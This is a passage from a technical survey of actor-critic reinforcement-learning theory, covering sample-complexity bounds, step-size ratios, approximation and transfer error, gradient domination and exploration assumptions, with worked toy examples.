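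The single-timescale proofs use the fact that the actor slows down as it approaches a stationary point. Its average step is α(∇J + b), so the average shift of ω\* is at most a constant times α(‖∇J‖ + ‖b‖). A small gradient therefore implies a small tracking error, and a small critic error implies a small gradient. Writing X for the average squared gap and Z for the average of ‖∇J‖², this gives a pair of inequalities:

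X ≤ a + cZ

Z ≤ d + eX

Here a and d contain the terms that shrink with more data, plus the approximation error. Substituting the second into the first gives X ≤ a + cd + ceX. If ce is below 1, then

X ≤ (a + cd)/(1 − ce)

and the bound on Z follows. If ce is 1 or more, the inequalities are consistent with errors of any size. The product ce measures how much of a critic error comes back after it has passed through the actor. Control engineers call this a small-gain argument, and c shrinks with the ratio α/β.

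A toy model shows how this works. The actor has one parameter θ and J = −θ²/2, so the gradient is −θ and the best policy has θ = 0. The critic has one weight ω, which should equal 5θ. Let x = ω − 5θ, and suppose this error adds −x to the actor's gradient estimate. One step is then

ω ← ω − βx,  θ ← θ − α(θ + x)

Ignoring terms of order α², the change in θ² is at most −αθ² + αx². Summing over T steps gives

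average θ² ≤ θ₀²/(αT) + average x²

so e = 1. For the critic, the new gap is x − (β − 5α)x + 5αθ. With r = α/β below 0.2, the same kind of calculation gives

average x² ≤ x₀²/((β − 5α)T) + (5r/(1 − 5r))² · average θ²

so c = (5r/(1−5r))². If the actor's step is a twentieth of the critic's, r is 0.05 and c is 1/9. The loop closes, and X ≤ 1.125a + 0.125d. At r = 0.1, c reaches 1 and the argument fails.

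The toy model converges for any r below 0.25, provided both steps are small. With β = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the errors oscillate and halve about every 700 steps. At r = 0.3, they double about every 700 steps. So this model does need a limit on the ratio, although the proof's limit is 2.5 times too strict. If the critic's error pushed the actor in the opposite direction, adding +x, the model would converge at every ratio. The inequalities use only the sizes of the errors, so they must also hold for the worse sign.

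Real updates also contain noise, which adds terms proportional to β to the critic's inequality and α to the actor's. With β = 1/√T and α = r/√T, everything in a and d except the approximation error shrinks like 1/√T, so the squared gradient norm does too, and ε⁻² samples are enough. Olshevsky and Gharesifard point out that slowing the actor further can only worsen the bound. The bounds contain α, 1/(αT), β and 1/(βT), and at least one of these shrinks more slowly than 1/√T if either step size shrinks at any other rate.

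### What the real proofs add

The toy model leaves out a difficulty caused by the actor's noise. Near a stationary point, the average actor step gets shorter, but individual steps don't, because each one depends on a random transition. If ω\*(θ) could have sharp corners, the random part of the steps would keep shifting the critic's target, leaving the constant lag from the two-timescale bound. The proofs therefore need ω\*(θ) to be smooth, so that the random shifts cancel on average to first order and leave a remainder proportional to α². This is why Chen and Zhao, following Chen, Sun and Yin, assume that the state distribution changes smoothly with the policy.

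In Olshevsky and Gharesifard's critic inequality, what remains of this noise and the approximation error add a term b₀√X, where b₀ is a constant. Solving the resulting quadratic changes the condition from ce < 1 to 2ce < 1. The largest ratio α/β that their argument allows is proportional to κ, so when the critic learns slowly, the actor must also learn slowly. The final sample count is κ⁻²ε⁻². Olshevsky and Gharesifard put the count of Chen, Sun and Yin at κ⁻⁴ε⁻². For κ = 0.01, κ⁻² is 10,000 and κ⁻⁴ is 100 million.

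Chen, Sun and Yin track one combined measure of progress instead of using separate inequalities. Chen and Zhao object that this proves convergence for the actor but not the critic.

In the average-reward setting, the estimate η also has to track the average reward of a changing policy, so Chen and Zhao solve three inequalities together instead of two. Their condition for solving them involves five constants. Three of these arise because the policy changes, so they scale with α/β, the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's. If those three equal α/β and the other two equal 1, the condition holds only when α/β is at most about 0.015. The theorem doesn't cover ratios above the threshold.

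### Reversing the timescales

Critic-actor methods reverse the two timescales, so the critic's step size shrinks faster than the actor's. In the two-timescale bound, σ is then less than ν, which makes the tracking exponent 2(σ−ν) negative, so the bound grows with time.

Proving convergence requires a different argument, which Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) gave for tabular policies and critics in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor? A Tale of Two Time Scales*. Guin and Bhatnagar later proved a version for tasks that end at a goal state. Both proofs rely on the algorithm's resemblance to value iteration. In the discounted setting, each round of value iteration shrinks the largest error in the table by a factor of γ, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99.

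The argument doesn't carry over directly to linear critics. For a fixed policy, looking ahead one step brings two value functions closer together because s and s′ have the same distribution. Choosing the best action in every state breaks this, because two value functions can rank different actions highest, and those actions lead to different states. The fit to the features also depends on which states the policy visits, and those can change abruptly when the critic's ranking of two actions flips.

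A fast actor can also become slow to change its policy. If it has pushed one parameter to θ = 10 in the two-state environment, it goes down with probability 0.00005, and the gradient in θ is about 5,000 times smaller than at θ = 0. If the critic then ranks the actions differently, the actor takes a long time to adjust, unless the algorithm keeps θ within a smaller range.

### The cost of a single trajectory

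When all samples come from one trajectory, the current state depends on earlier policies. The proof for a fixed policy relies on the current state being nearly independent of the state τ steps earlier, where τ is the mixing time. When the policy changes, the states in between come from τ slightly different policies, none of which is the current one.

Wu and colleagues handle this by comparing the real trajectory with an imaginary one that starts from the same state τ steps ago but keeps the policy fixed from then on. The imaginary trajectory has nearly reached its long-run distribution after τ steps, so its last transition is almost a fresh sample. The real policy keeps changing, moving a distance of order kα after k steps, and the resulting differences between the trajectories add up to order ατ² after τ steps. This bias adds directly to the bound on the squared gradient norm. Since τ grows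 like log T, it produces the (log T)²/√T term in Chen and Zhao's theorem.

The logarithmic factor in the rate hides a dependence on the mixing time. In the two-state environment, suppose the policy stays in its current state with probability 0.99. At T = 10⁶, α is 0.001 and τ must be about 309 for the proof, so ατ² is about 95, too large to be a useful bound on a squared gradient. At T = 10¹², τ is about 650 and ατ² is 0.42. With constants of 1, this term therefore falls below 0.5 only after on the order of a trillion steps, although the stated rate matches the rate for independent samples up to logarithms.

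In the analysis of Xu and colleagues, the bias from correlated transitions averages out within a batch at the same rate as the noise, so using a single trajectory instead of independent samples doesn't change the order of the sample count. However, the trajectory used to collect data for the actor jumps back to a starting state with probability 1−γ at each step, about once every 100 steps at γ = 0.99. This gives the discounted state frequencies that the policy gradient theorem requires, but the learner has to be able to restart the environment.

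In the 2023 version of their paper, Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro defend independent sampling by arguing that the usual alternative, assuming exponential mixing, is also unrealistic because many environments don't mix at that rate. The other analyses need exponential mixing to hold for every policy the actor might reach.

### The approximation error

None of these schedules removes the critic's approximation error. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro avoid it only by assuming that the critic can represent every Q exactly. The other bounds that track this error have a floor on ‖∇J‖². For Wu and colleagues and Chen and Zhao, the floor is proportional to ε_app, the critic's root-mean-square error at the TD fixed point. For Xu and colleagues and Olshevsky and Gharesifard, it is proportional to the square of a similar error.

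The difference is large when the error is small. If ε_app is 0.01 and the constants are 1, the ε_app floor allows a gradient norm of 0.1 and the ε_app² floor allows 0.01. The difference also looks avoidable, at least in the actor's inequality. In the proof, the bias from approximation error, whose norm is at most a constant times ε_app, is multiplied by ‖∇J‖. Replacing ‖∇J‖ by a constant leaves ε_app, whereas bounding the product by half the sum of the squares leaves ε_app².

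The constants in the bound on the bias also matter, and in the discounted setting they include the factor 1/(1−γ). If γ = 0.99, the average critic error is 0.01 and the norm of ∇log π is at most 1, the version of the bound that Olshevsky and Gharesifard use allows a bias of up to 1.

The earlier two-state example has a real floor, because the critic predicts the same value everywhere and its bias cancels the whole gradient. The squared gradient norm starts at 0.0625, and more samples give the actor no information about which way to move. The critic's ε_app is 0.5 here, so with constants of 1 the two kinds of floor would be 0.5 and 0.25.

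## When do the guarantees reach the best policy?

A gradient close to zero means that the actor has nearly stopped improving, which can also happen at a bad policy. To guarantee a good policy, a theorem has to bound the shortfall in reward, J\* − J, by something that training makes small. For some policies, the shortfall is at most a multiple of the gradient norm, a bound called gradient domination.

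### Gradient domination

Suppose that the actor is a softmax policy with one parameter θ(s,a) for every state and action, so that π(a|s) is proportional to e^θ(s,a). In the discounted setting, its gradient has the components

∂J/∂θ(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) · d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s. Let d\* be the same distribution for the best policy, and a\*(s) the action that the best policy takes in s. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is 1/(1−γ) times the sum over states of d\*(s)A(s,a\*(s)). Replacing each advantage by the matching gradient component gives

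J\* − J = Σ_s [d\*(s)/d(s)] · [1/π(a\*(s)|s)] · ∂J/∂θ(s,a\*(s))

The shortfall is therefore a weighted sum of gradient components, and it is zero wherever the gradient is zero, as long as no weight is infinite. Let C be the largest ratio d\*(s)/d(s) and c the smallest probability that the actor gives to a best action. With |𝒮| states,

J\* − J ≤ √|𝒮| · (C/c) · ‖∇J‖

Kumar and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on critic momentum builds on this inequality, credit it to Mei and colleagues.

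The constants can be very large. In the two-state environment, the nearly worst policy goes up with probability 0.001 and visits High 1000 times less often than the best policy. The weight for High is therefore 1000 × 1000, or a million. The gradient component for going up from High is about a millionth, and its product with the weight is 0.999, the whole shortfall. But the inequality applies the weight of a million to the full gradient norm of 0.0014, so it bounds the shortfall by about 2000, even though the reward can't exceed 1.

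### State mismatch and rare actions

C is large when the actor rarely visits the states that the best policy visits often. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives a severe example, a chain of states where one of four actions leads towards the only reward, at the far end. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Suppose the chain has 602 states, γ = 600/601, and the policy gives every action some probability but gives the right one less than a quarter in each state. The gradient's norm is then at most 3⁻¹⁵⁰, about 3 × 10⁻⁷², yet the policy's return is at least 75 below the best. This bound holds for the exact gradient, so more data wouldn't help, and the gradient would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Algorithms that deliberately explore need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the chain.

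In the discounted setting, starting training episodes in every state keeps C finite. If episodes start in s with probability μ(s), every policy spends at least a fraction (1−γ)μ(s) of its discounted time in s. With 100 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, C is at most 10,000. Arda and Eryilmaz point out that this doesn't work in the average-reward setting, because the long-run state frequencies don't depend on where the agent starts.

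The factor 1/c arises because each gradient component contains π(a|s), which makes the component tiny for an action that the actor almost never takes, however good the action is. Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy still converges to the best policy if every state is a possible starting state. Their theorem gives no rate, and they conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

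Adding a small multiple of the average of log π(a|s) to the objective gives a convergence rate. This bonus pushes up the probability of any action that the actor chooses less often than a uniform policy would. A rare action with a positive advantage then gets two upward pushes, so the gradient can't be close to zero while such an action exists. The bound on the number of steps is polynomial but still huge. For the two-state environment with γ = 0.99 and both states equally likely at the start, it is about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps to come within 1 of the best return.

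Natural policy gradient avoids both constants when the advantages are exact. For a softmax table, multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ cancels d(s) and π(a|s), so θ(s,a) changes in proportion to A(s,a) alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method comes within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, for any number of states and actions. In the same example, this bound is 20,000 updates.

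### From ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻² samples

The single-timescale proofs in the previous section use on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples to reduce the gradient norm to ε, and gradient domination then implies that the shortfall is at most a constant times ε. An earlier paper by Navdeep Kumar, Priyank Agrawal, Giorgia Ramponi and others (2025) reduced the number of samples to order ε⁻³ by using gradient domination at every step instead of once at the end.

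A simplified recursion shows the gain. Let Δ_k be the shortfall after k steps and α the step size of the actor, with the critic's in a fixed ratio to it. One step improves J by about α‖∇J‖², and ‖∇J‖ is at least a constant times Δ_k, so

Δ_{k+1} ≤ Δ_k − bα Δ_k² + noise

where b contains the factor (c/C)². Suppose that the noise is of order α² and α = k^(−q). Progress alone would make Δ_k fall like k^(−(1−q)), while the noise keeps it above a level of order √α, or k^(−q/2). The two exponents are equal at q = 2/3, which gives Δ_k of order k^(−1/3) and ε⁻³ samples. If the noise were only of order α³, its level would be of order α. The best q would then be 1/2, with Δ_k of order k^(−1/2) and ε⁻² samples. No algorithm can do better than ε⁻² in general.

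Kumar and colleagues reach this rate by reducing the noise in both the actor and the critic to order α³. The actor needs no new mechanism for this. Its update changes one table entry by α times the estimated advantage of the sampled action, and at a stationary point every action the policy takes has zero advantage. With an accurate critic, the mean squared length of the update is therefore at most a constant times α²‖∇J‖. This bound is at most a small multiple of α‖∇J‖², which the actor's progress outweighs, plus a term of order α³.

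The critic's noise doesn't fade in the same way, because the next state stays random even when the critic is right. The algorithm reduces this noise with STORM, a form of momentum. Ordinary momentum averages the current TD error with earlier ones, which reduces noise but mixes in errors from outdated critics. STORM computes each transition's TD error twice, once with the current critic and policy and once with the previous ones, and adds the difference to the running average. Both errors use the same random reward and next state, so most of the noise cancels in the difference, which updates the average for the change in critic and policy.

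### What the buffer fixes

The correction works only if old and new samples come from nearly the same distribution of states and actions. In actor-critic training, this distribution changes with the policy. The change at step k is of order k^(−1/2), or about 0.001 at step one million. The momentum averages over a number of steps proportional to k, which is far too many when the distribution changes this fast.

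The algorithm therefore stores the most recent part of its history, a fixed fraction of the total, and draws each critic sample uniformly from this buffer. If the fraction is a tenth, the buffer holds 100,000 transitions after a million steps, so each new transition changes the sampling distribution by about one part in 100,000. The buffer's memory use grows with training time, and the algorithm must also store a copy of the previous critic. Kumar and colleagues expect a buffer of fixed size to work well in practice.

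The theorem is for table-based critics. An old transition can still be used to learn about a new policy, because its reward and next state depend only on the state and action, and the target averages over next actions using the current policy's probabilities. Each table entry also learns separately. A linear critic shares weights between states, so TD can diverge when it learns off-policy from older policies' data.

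Even for a table, the proof assumes that the average TD update reduces the squared distance to the true values for every sampling distribution, which is false in general. Suppose the policy in the two-state environment always goes up, 90% of the data come from Low, and the table underestimates the value of Low by 1 and of High by 2. With γ = 0.99, the average update lowers the estimate for Low by about 0.88 times the step size and barely raises the one for High, so the squared distance grows, although TD would still converge eventually. The ε⁻² guarantee therefore holds only if the average update reduces this distance under the buffer's mixture of data throughout training.

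In a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, the new method did better than the ε⁻³ method. The two methods also used different step-size schedules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of momentum or the buffer.

### Transfer error

Gradient domination in this form needs a separate parameter for every state and action. Policies with shared parameters can have bad local optima. Consider a task with two steps. The agent first chooses up or down, which takes it to state U or state D, and then chooses again. Choosing up twice earns 10, choosing down twice earns 5, and anything else earns 0. If one parameter sets the same probability p of going up in all three states, then

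J = 10p² + 5(1−p)²

Below p = 1/3, the return falls as p rises, so gradient ascent from p = 0.2 ends at p = 0 with a return of 5. With separate parameters, the gradient would keep raising the probability of going up in U as long as the agent sometimes visits U.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse natural policy gradient for policies of this kind, where π(a|s) is proportional to e^(θ·φ(s,a)) for a list of features φ. At each update, a linear critic w·φ(s,a) fits Q under the current policy, and θ moves by a step size times w. The guarantee covers the best policy found in T updates, and any comparison policy can take the place of the best one:

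J\* − J ≤ BW/(1−γ) · √(2 log|𝒜| / T) + √(4|𝒜| κ ε_stat / (1−γ)³) + √(4|𝒜| ε_bias) / (1−γ)

The first term is the optimisation error, where B and W limit the lengths of the features and of w. The second comes from finite data, and ε_stat is the amount by which the critic's mean squared error on the actor's own data exceeds that of the best linear fit. The third contains the transfer error ε_bias, which is the mean squared error of that best fit in the states that the best policy visits, with actions chosen uniformly. More data or more updates do not reduce ε_bias.

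In the two-step task with p close to 0, the critic can learn one number for "up" and one for "down". The actor's data come almost entirely from the first state and from D, where up is worth about 0 and down about 5, so the critic fits them almost perfectly. In U, however, the true values are 10 for up and 0 for down. The best policy makes half of its decisions in U, so the transfer error is about 31. The actor then keeps choosing down.

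Statistical error carries over to the best policy's states more easily than the misfit of the best linear critic does. Statistical error is the difference between the learned linear critic and the best one, so it is a linear function of the features. Good data about each feature therefore limit it everywhere. The number κ is the largest factor by which the mean square of any linear function of the features can grow between the state-action pairs where training starts and the best policy's states. With a suitable choice of starting pairs, κ depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. The misfit is not a linear function of the features, so κ doesn't limit it.

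For two actions and γ = 0.99, a root-mean-square transfer error of 0.1 reduces the return by up to 28, out of a maximum of 100. A statistical error of the same size with κ = 10 gives a bound of 894, so the critic's statistical error would have to be about 0.0001 for this term to fall to 1. If ε_stat falls like 1/√N with N samples per update, reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples in total.

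### Global rates with a linear critic

Ganesh, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, bring this down to order ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors, with a linear TD critic of V on a single trajectory. Their actor can be any policy for which ∇log π is bounded and changes smoothly with θ. After T transitions, the average policy falls short of the best reward by at most order

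√ε_app + √ε_bias + t_mix³/√T

ignoring logarithms. Here ε_app is a mean squared error of the critic, and ε_bias is a transfer error for fitting the advantage with ∇log π.

The improvement comes from separating the bias of the actor's update from its noise. Ganesh and colleagues show that the shortfall grows in proportion to the bias, which is the distance between the average estimate of the natural gradient at each update and its true value. Random errors that average to zero contribute only through their square. In earlier proofs, the shortfall grew in proportion to the full typical size of the critic's error. With T = 10⁸, the algorithm makes about 10,000 actor updates, each after about 10,000 critic updates. Up to constants, the typical critic error is 0.01, but its bias and its squared error are both about 0.0001.

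Correlated samples would normally leave a larger bias. To avoid this, the algorithm uses a run of random length for each critic update: 2 transitions with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, up to a limit. It takes the update from one transition and adds the run's length times the difference between the average update over the whole run and the average over its first half. On average, the terms for different lengths telescope, leaving the same bias as a run of the maximum length. For a limit of 10⁸, the average run has only about 26 transitions. The estimates are noisier, but the algorithm doesn't need the mixing time as an input.

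The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F stays above a fixed positive number for all policies. Some Gaussian policies for continuous actions satisfy this. For softmax policies, this eigenvalue falls towards zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so such a policy cannot approach the best policy in the two-state environment while satisfying the assumption.

Arda and Eryilmaz don't need this condition. Their actor is a softmax policy in the critic's features, and their guarantee covers the last policy with high probability. Their error-floor recursion, with its mismatch factors χ, C₊ and C\*, needs only about χ accurate critics. The squared multiplier between critic error and shortfall is of order χ²C₊ + C\*, so with d features the leading term in the total number of transitions is

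d · t_mix³ · χ(χ²C₊ + C\*) / ε²

up to logarithms. The target ε can't be smaller than a multiple of the critic's approximation error. In the two-state environment, the factor with χ is at most 40 if the probability of going up starts at 0.5 and only rises. If it starts at 0.001, the factor can reach about 10¹⁵. The state mismatch and rare actions that make gradient domination weak therefore affect this bound too, through the critic's data.

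### An exact critic removes the actor's noise

The ε⁻² limit applies to the original problem. Many practical algorithms add an entropy bonus, −λ log π(a|s), to each reward so that the policy stays random. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with this bonus and an exact critic, an actor with a tabular softmax policy needs only order log(1/ε) samples.

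A single decision with rewards 1 and 0 shows why. With λ = 0.5, the best regularised policy chooses the better action with probability 0.88. Including the bonus, both actions are then worth 1.06, so both have an advantage of zero, and the actor's update is exactly zero whichever one it samples. Without the critic's value as a baseline, each update would be scaled by 1.06, and the updates would cancel only on average.

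In general, the sampled update contains A(s,a) with probability d(s)π(a|s). Its mean square weights A² by d(s)π(a|s), while the squared gradient norm weights it by the square of this. The variance is therefore at most

‖∇J‖² / ((1−γ) ρ_min π_min)

where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state and π_min the smallest action probability. The actor's progress is also proportional to ‖∇J‖², so a small enough constant step size always makes progress on average. In the regularised problem, ‖∇J‖² is at least some μ times the shortfall, so the shortfall shrinks by a fixed factor per step.

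With a learned critic, convergence stays geometric only while the critic's mean squared error is below a small multiple of μ times the current shortfall. Reaching a shortfall of ε at this rate therefore requires a root-mean-square error of order √(με). If μ were 0.01 and the other constants 1, the required error would be 0.01 for a shortfall of 0.01 and 0.001 for a shortfall of 0.0001. The log(1/ε) iteration count does not include the samples needed to train such a critic.

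Labbi and colleagues make the actor's steps proportional to ε for small ε, so that the critic's remaining noise averages out over many updates. The critic's bias still has to be small, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) critic updates per actor update. The total is about 1/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem's constants are too large for its sample bound to be a useful prediction of training time. The algorithm keeps every action probability above a threshold set by the proof. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, two actions and two equally likely starting states, this threshold is about 10⁻¹⁴³⁰⁰, and the sample bound contains its inverse cube. The best regularised policy can also fall short of the best reward by up to λ log|𝒜|/(1−γ), which is 0.69 out of 10 in this example. Lowering λ reduces this gap but makes the threshold exponentially smaller.

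In experiments on gridworlds and random environments with 4 to 16 states, Labbi and colleagues ran 8 to 64 critic updates per actor update. More critic updates brought the results closer to those with an exact critic. They compared runs at equal numbers of actor updates, so the run with 64 critic updates per actor update used about eight times as much critic data as the run with 8.

### Tables and function approximation

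| Result | Actor | Critic | Samples for a shortfall of ε, up to logs | Policy covered | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Softmax table | Table | ε⁻² | Last | None |
| Labbi and colleagues, exact critic | Softmax table | Exact | log(1/ε), for the actor alone | Last | Effect of the entropy bonus |
| Labbi and colleagues, learned critic | Softmax table | Table | ε⁻¹ | Last | Effect of the entropy bonus |
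| Agarwal and colleagues | Softmax of linear features | Linear | ε⁻⁶ or better | Best during training | Transfer error |
| Ganesh and colleagues | General smooth policy | Linear | ε⁻² | Average | Approximation and transfer error |
| Arda and Eryilmaz | Softmax of the critic's features | Linear | ε⁻² | Last | Approximation error |

The results that leave no error from the critic or the policy class are all tabular, as is Hamza and Chen's last-iterate result. With a linear critic, the shortfall can be made arbitrarily small only if the critic's features also fit the values in the states the best policy visits. Both ε⁻² results for linear critics also use double loops. For a natural actor-critic that updates the actor and critic at every step, the compatible-features analysis described earlier gives order ε⁻³. Global rates for neural critics need further conditions on the network.

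## What do the theorems assume about exploration?

A critic learns only from the states and actions in its data, and in on-policy training the actor determines which ones appear. Most theorems therefore assume two things about every policy the actor's parameters can produce.

Uniform mixing means that constants c and ρ < 1 exist such that, under every policy and from every starting state, the state distribution after t steps is within cρᵗ of that policy's long-run distribution. The feature condition requires TD learning's pull towards its fixed point to have at least some strength κ > 0, the same κ that appeared in the earlier sample bounds. If x is the gap between the critic's weights and that point, then for every x and every policy,

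E[ (φ(s)·x)(φ(s)·x − γφ(s′)·x) ] ≥ κ‖x‖²

The usual form of the condition is that the matrix E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] is positive definite, or equivalently that its negative is negative definite. It fails if some policy never visits the states where two features differ.

Both conditions are still standard. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) and *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) assume them for all policy parameters. The 2026 paper also assumes that J is strongly concave, which is false even in the two-state environment.

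### The worst policy sets the constants

In the two-state environment, a softmax actor can come arbitrarily close to never changing state by almost always going down from Low and up from High, so no single ρ < 1 holds for all policies. Limiting each parameter to between −10 and 10 restores uniform mixing, but the slowest policy allowed changes state about once in 22,000 steps and takes about 68,000 steps to come within 0.001 of its long-run distribution.

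The feature condition has the same problem. With average reward, γ is replaced by 1, and the left side of the condition equals half the mean squared change in φ·x from one state to the next. For the critic with feature −1 in Low and +1 in High, the slowest policy limits κ to about 0.00009.

A limit of 3 instead of 10 reduces the mixing time to about 62 steps, but the best allowed policy then earns 0.953 per step instead of 1. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) accepts this trade-off by keeping the actor's parameters in a bounded region. It assumes that every policy in the region reaches some reference state within a bounded expected time. The actor's shortfall shrinks like (log n)/n after n steps, but only relative to the best policy in the region.

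The best policy in this environment always goes up and mixes in one step, but the constants come from a policy that the actor may never approach.

### Why the conditions are circular

A natural fix is to impose the conditions only on the policies the actor produces during training. Hamza and Chen object that this is circular, because the theorem is supposed to establish which policies the actor produces, but one must already know them to check whether the theorem applies.

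For a table-based critic of Q, the feature condition also conflicts with the goal of training. If the table is wrong for only one state-action pair, the left side is at most the squared error times the share of time the policy spends on that pair. κ therefore can't exceed the frequency of the rarest pair, but a good actor makes bad actions rare. By the performance difference lemma, if an action is worse than the best one by Δ in some state, a policy with shortfall ε takes that action there for at most a fraction (1−γ)ε/Δ of its discounted time. For γ = 0.9, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is one step in a thousand.

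Hamza and Chen prove that, for any κ, the condition fails for all policies close enough to an optimal policy that never takes the bad action. A theorem therefore can't assume one κ throughout training and also conclude that the actor reaches the best policy, unless no action is worse than any other. A small κ may be enough for a fixed target ε, but κ has to shrink as ε does, so the "constants" in a rate such as ε⁻² also grow.

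*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Wang and Cui, 2026) drops the feature condition but keeps uniform mixing. Its critic solves for the TD fixed point directly from a stretch of T transitions, with a ridge penalty λ that pulls the weights towards zero. The penalty guarantees a solution under every policy, but it doesn't make up for missing data. In a tabular critic with γ = 0, the estimate for a state-action pair that makes up a fraction f of the data is f/(f+λ) times the pair's average reward. With f = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the estimate is about 9% of the correct value.

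Their theorem tolerates such errors because the actor uses the observed rewards up to the end of the stretch and the critic's prediction only for the rewards after it. The prediction's average weight over the stretch is at most γ/((1−γ)T), or about 0.1 for γ = 0.99 and T = 1000. The critic also serves as a baseline, where its errors average out. The theorem bounds only the gradient norm.

### Testing a condition on every weighting

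The ε⁻² theorem of Kumar and colleagues for a table-based critic uses a broader version of the feature condition. Let x(s,a) be the table's error, Q^π − Q, and let δ(s,a) be the average TD error for that pair under policy π. Let D be any set of nonzero weights on the state-action pairs that sum to one. Then

Σ D(s,a) x(s,a) δ(s,a) ≥ κ Σ x(s,a)²

has to hold for every policy and every D. Taken literally, this is impossible in any problem with at least two state-action pairs, because D can put as little weight as it likes on one of them and κ can't exceed that weight.

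The paper's appendix gives the intended reading. The weights have to stay above some positive constant, and D is the average of the visit frequencies of the recent policies whose data are in the buffer. The lower bound alone doesn't repair the condition, as a chain with one action per state shows. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. If the table's errors are x₁ and x₂, the average TD errors are x₁ − γx₂ and (1−γ)x₂, so the left side is

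d₁x₁² − γd₁x₁x₂ + (1−γ)d₂x₂²

This is positive for all nonzero errors only if d₂/d₁ is greater than γ²/(4(1−γ)), which is 2.025 at γ = 0.9, so equal weights fail. For example, if the table is 1 too low in state 1 and 2 too low in state 2, equal weights make the left side 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.2. The target for state 1 includes the estimate for state 2, so it is 1.8 too low, and the update lowers state 1's estimate further. One average update with a step size of 1 changes the errors to 1.4 and 1.9, which raises their sum of squares from 5 to 5.57. TD still converges on this chain, because state 2's error shrinks to zero regardless of state 1, and state 1's error then does too.

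Starting from state 1, the policy's own discounted visit frequencies give weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Their ratio is 9, and the condition holds with κ ≈ 0.05. On-policy weights always satisfy the condition. When the current state-action pair is drawn from them, the probability that a given pair comes next is at most 1/γ times that pair's weight, so the left side is at least (1−√γ) times the weighted mean squared error.

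A buffer with data from several policies breaks this link between a pair and its successor, because its states come from past policies while the TD targets use the current policy's next action. The counterexample in the two-state environment used such a mixture. Earlier analyses did not face this problem because they used only the current policy's frequencies. The chain has only one policy, so a buffer there would contain the right frequencies.

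Small actor steps don't exclude such mixtures, because the buffer spans so many policies that the oldest and newest may have little in common. Kumar and colleagues argue that the buffer's average frequencies are likely to be more diverse than a single policy's. But equal weights, which are as diverse as possible, fail on the chain. The paper leaves relaxing the assumption to future work.

### One policy that connects all states

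Hamza and Chen replace both conditions with a single assumption about the environment, that some policy can get from every state to every other state. The algorithm doesn't have to know this policy or ever follow it.

A method that learns from one trajectory needs at least this condition to visit every state again and again. A trajectory that does so contains a route from each state to every other state, and a policy that gives every action some probability can follow all of those routes. The chain does not meet the condition because no transition leads back to state 1.

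The same reasoning applies to data collection. If some policy connects the states, so does every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. Hamza and Chen therefore fix one of these as the behaviour policy, for example choosing actions uniformly at random. Only this policy's mixing matters, and the actor can become fully greedy because it never collects data. At each step, the actor moves a fraction ω of the way from its current policy towards one that is greedy, or nearly greedy, for the critic's table. The critic updates one table entry with step size α, using a target that averages over the actor's next actions.

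The proof follows two quantities. V_t is the square of the largest gap between the best values and the values of the actor's policy, and W_t is half the critic's weighted squared error for that policy. Leaving out sampling noise and the error from steps that are not fully greedy, their expected values satisfy

V_{t+1} ≤ (1 − (1−γ)ω) V_t + C ω W_t

W_{t+1} ≤ (1 − cα) W_t + ½(1−γ) ω V_t

The inequality for V comes from policy iteration. A full greedy step multiplies the gap by γ, so taking a fraction ω of that step removes about a fraction (1−γ)ω of the gap, and critic errors reduce this improvement. In the inequality for W, the last term comes from tracking error, which is small when the actor has little room to improve.

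If the actor's step is small enough that CωW is less than half of cαW, adding the two inequalities shows that V + W shrinks by a factor of about 1 − (1−γ)ω/2 per step. This is the small-gain argument from the stationary-point proofs, applied to the shortfall itself. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the noise leaves a squared gap of order (log T)/T, so the last policy comes within ε of the best after order ε⁻² log(1/ε) samples.

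The constants are enormous. For the version whose target averages over next actions, with n states and m actions, the bound is of order

m²n² / ((1−γ)¹⁴ π_min⁴ μ_min⁴ log(1/σ)) · log(1/ε)/ε²

where π_min and μ_min are the behaviour policy's smallest action probability and state frequency, and σ describes how fast it mixes. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9 and random actions, the factors other than the mixing and ε terms come to about 4 × 10¹⁷. The method is single-timescale, but the paper's condition on the ratio of step sizes makes the actor's step about 200 million times smaller than the critic's in this example.

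One lemma in the proof also needs correcting. To avoid the problem in the chain test, Hamza and Chen measure the critic's error with unequal weights. On the chain with equal sampling, if state 2's squared error counts nine times as much as state 1's, the total falls from 37 to 34.45 after the update that raised the unweighted sum. The lemma is stated for one set of weights that works for every policy, but no such set exists. In a problem with one state, two actions, γ = 0.9 and random behaviour, if the actor always takes the first action, the weight on that action's error must be at least 2.7 times the other weight. If the actor always takes the second action, the reverse holds. Each policy does have suitable weights, and they change smoothly with the policy. Letting the weights follow the actor should add a term of order ωW, which a smaller actor step could absorb, so the ε⁻² rate probably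 still holds with worse constants.

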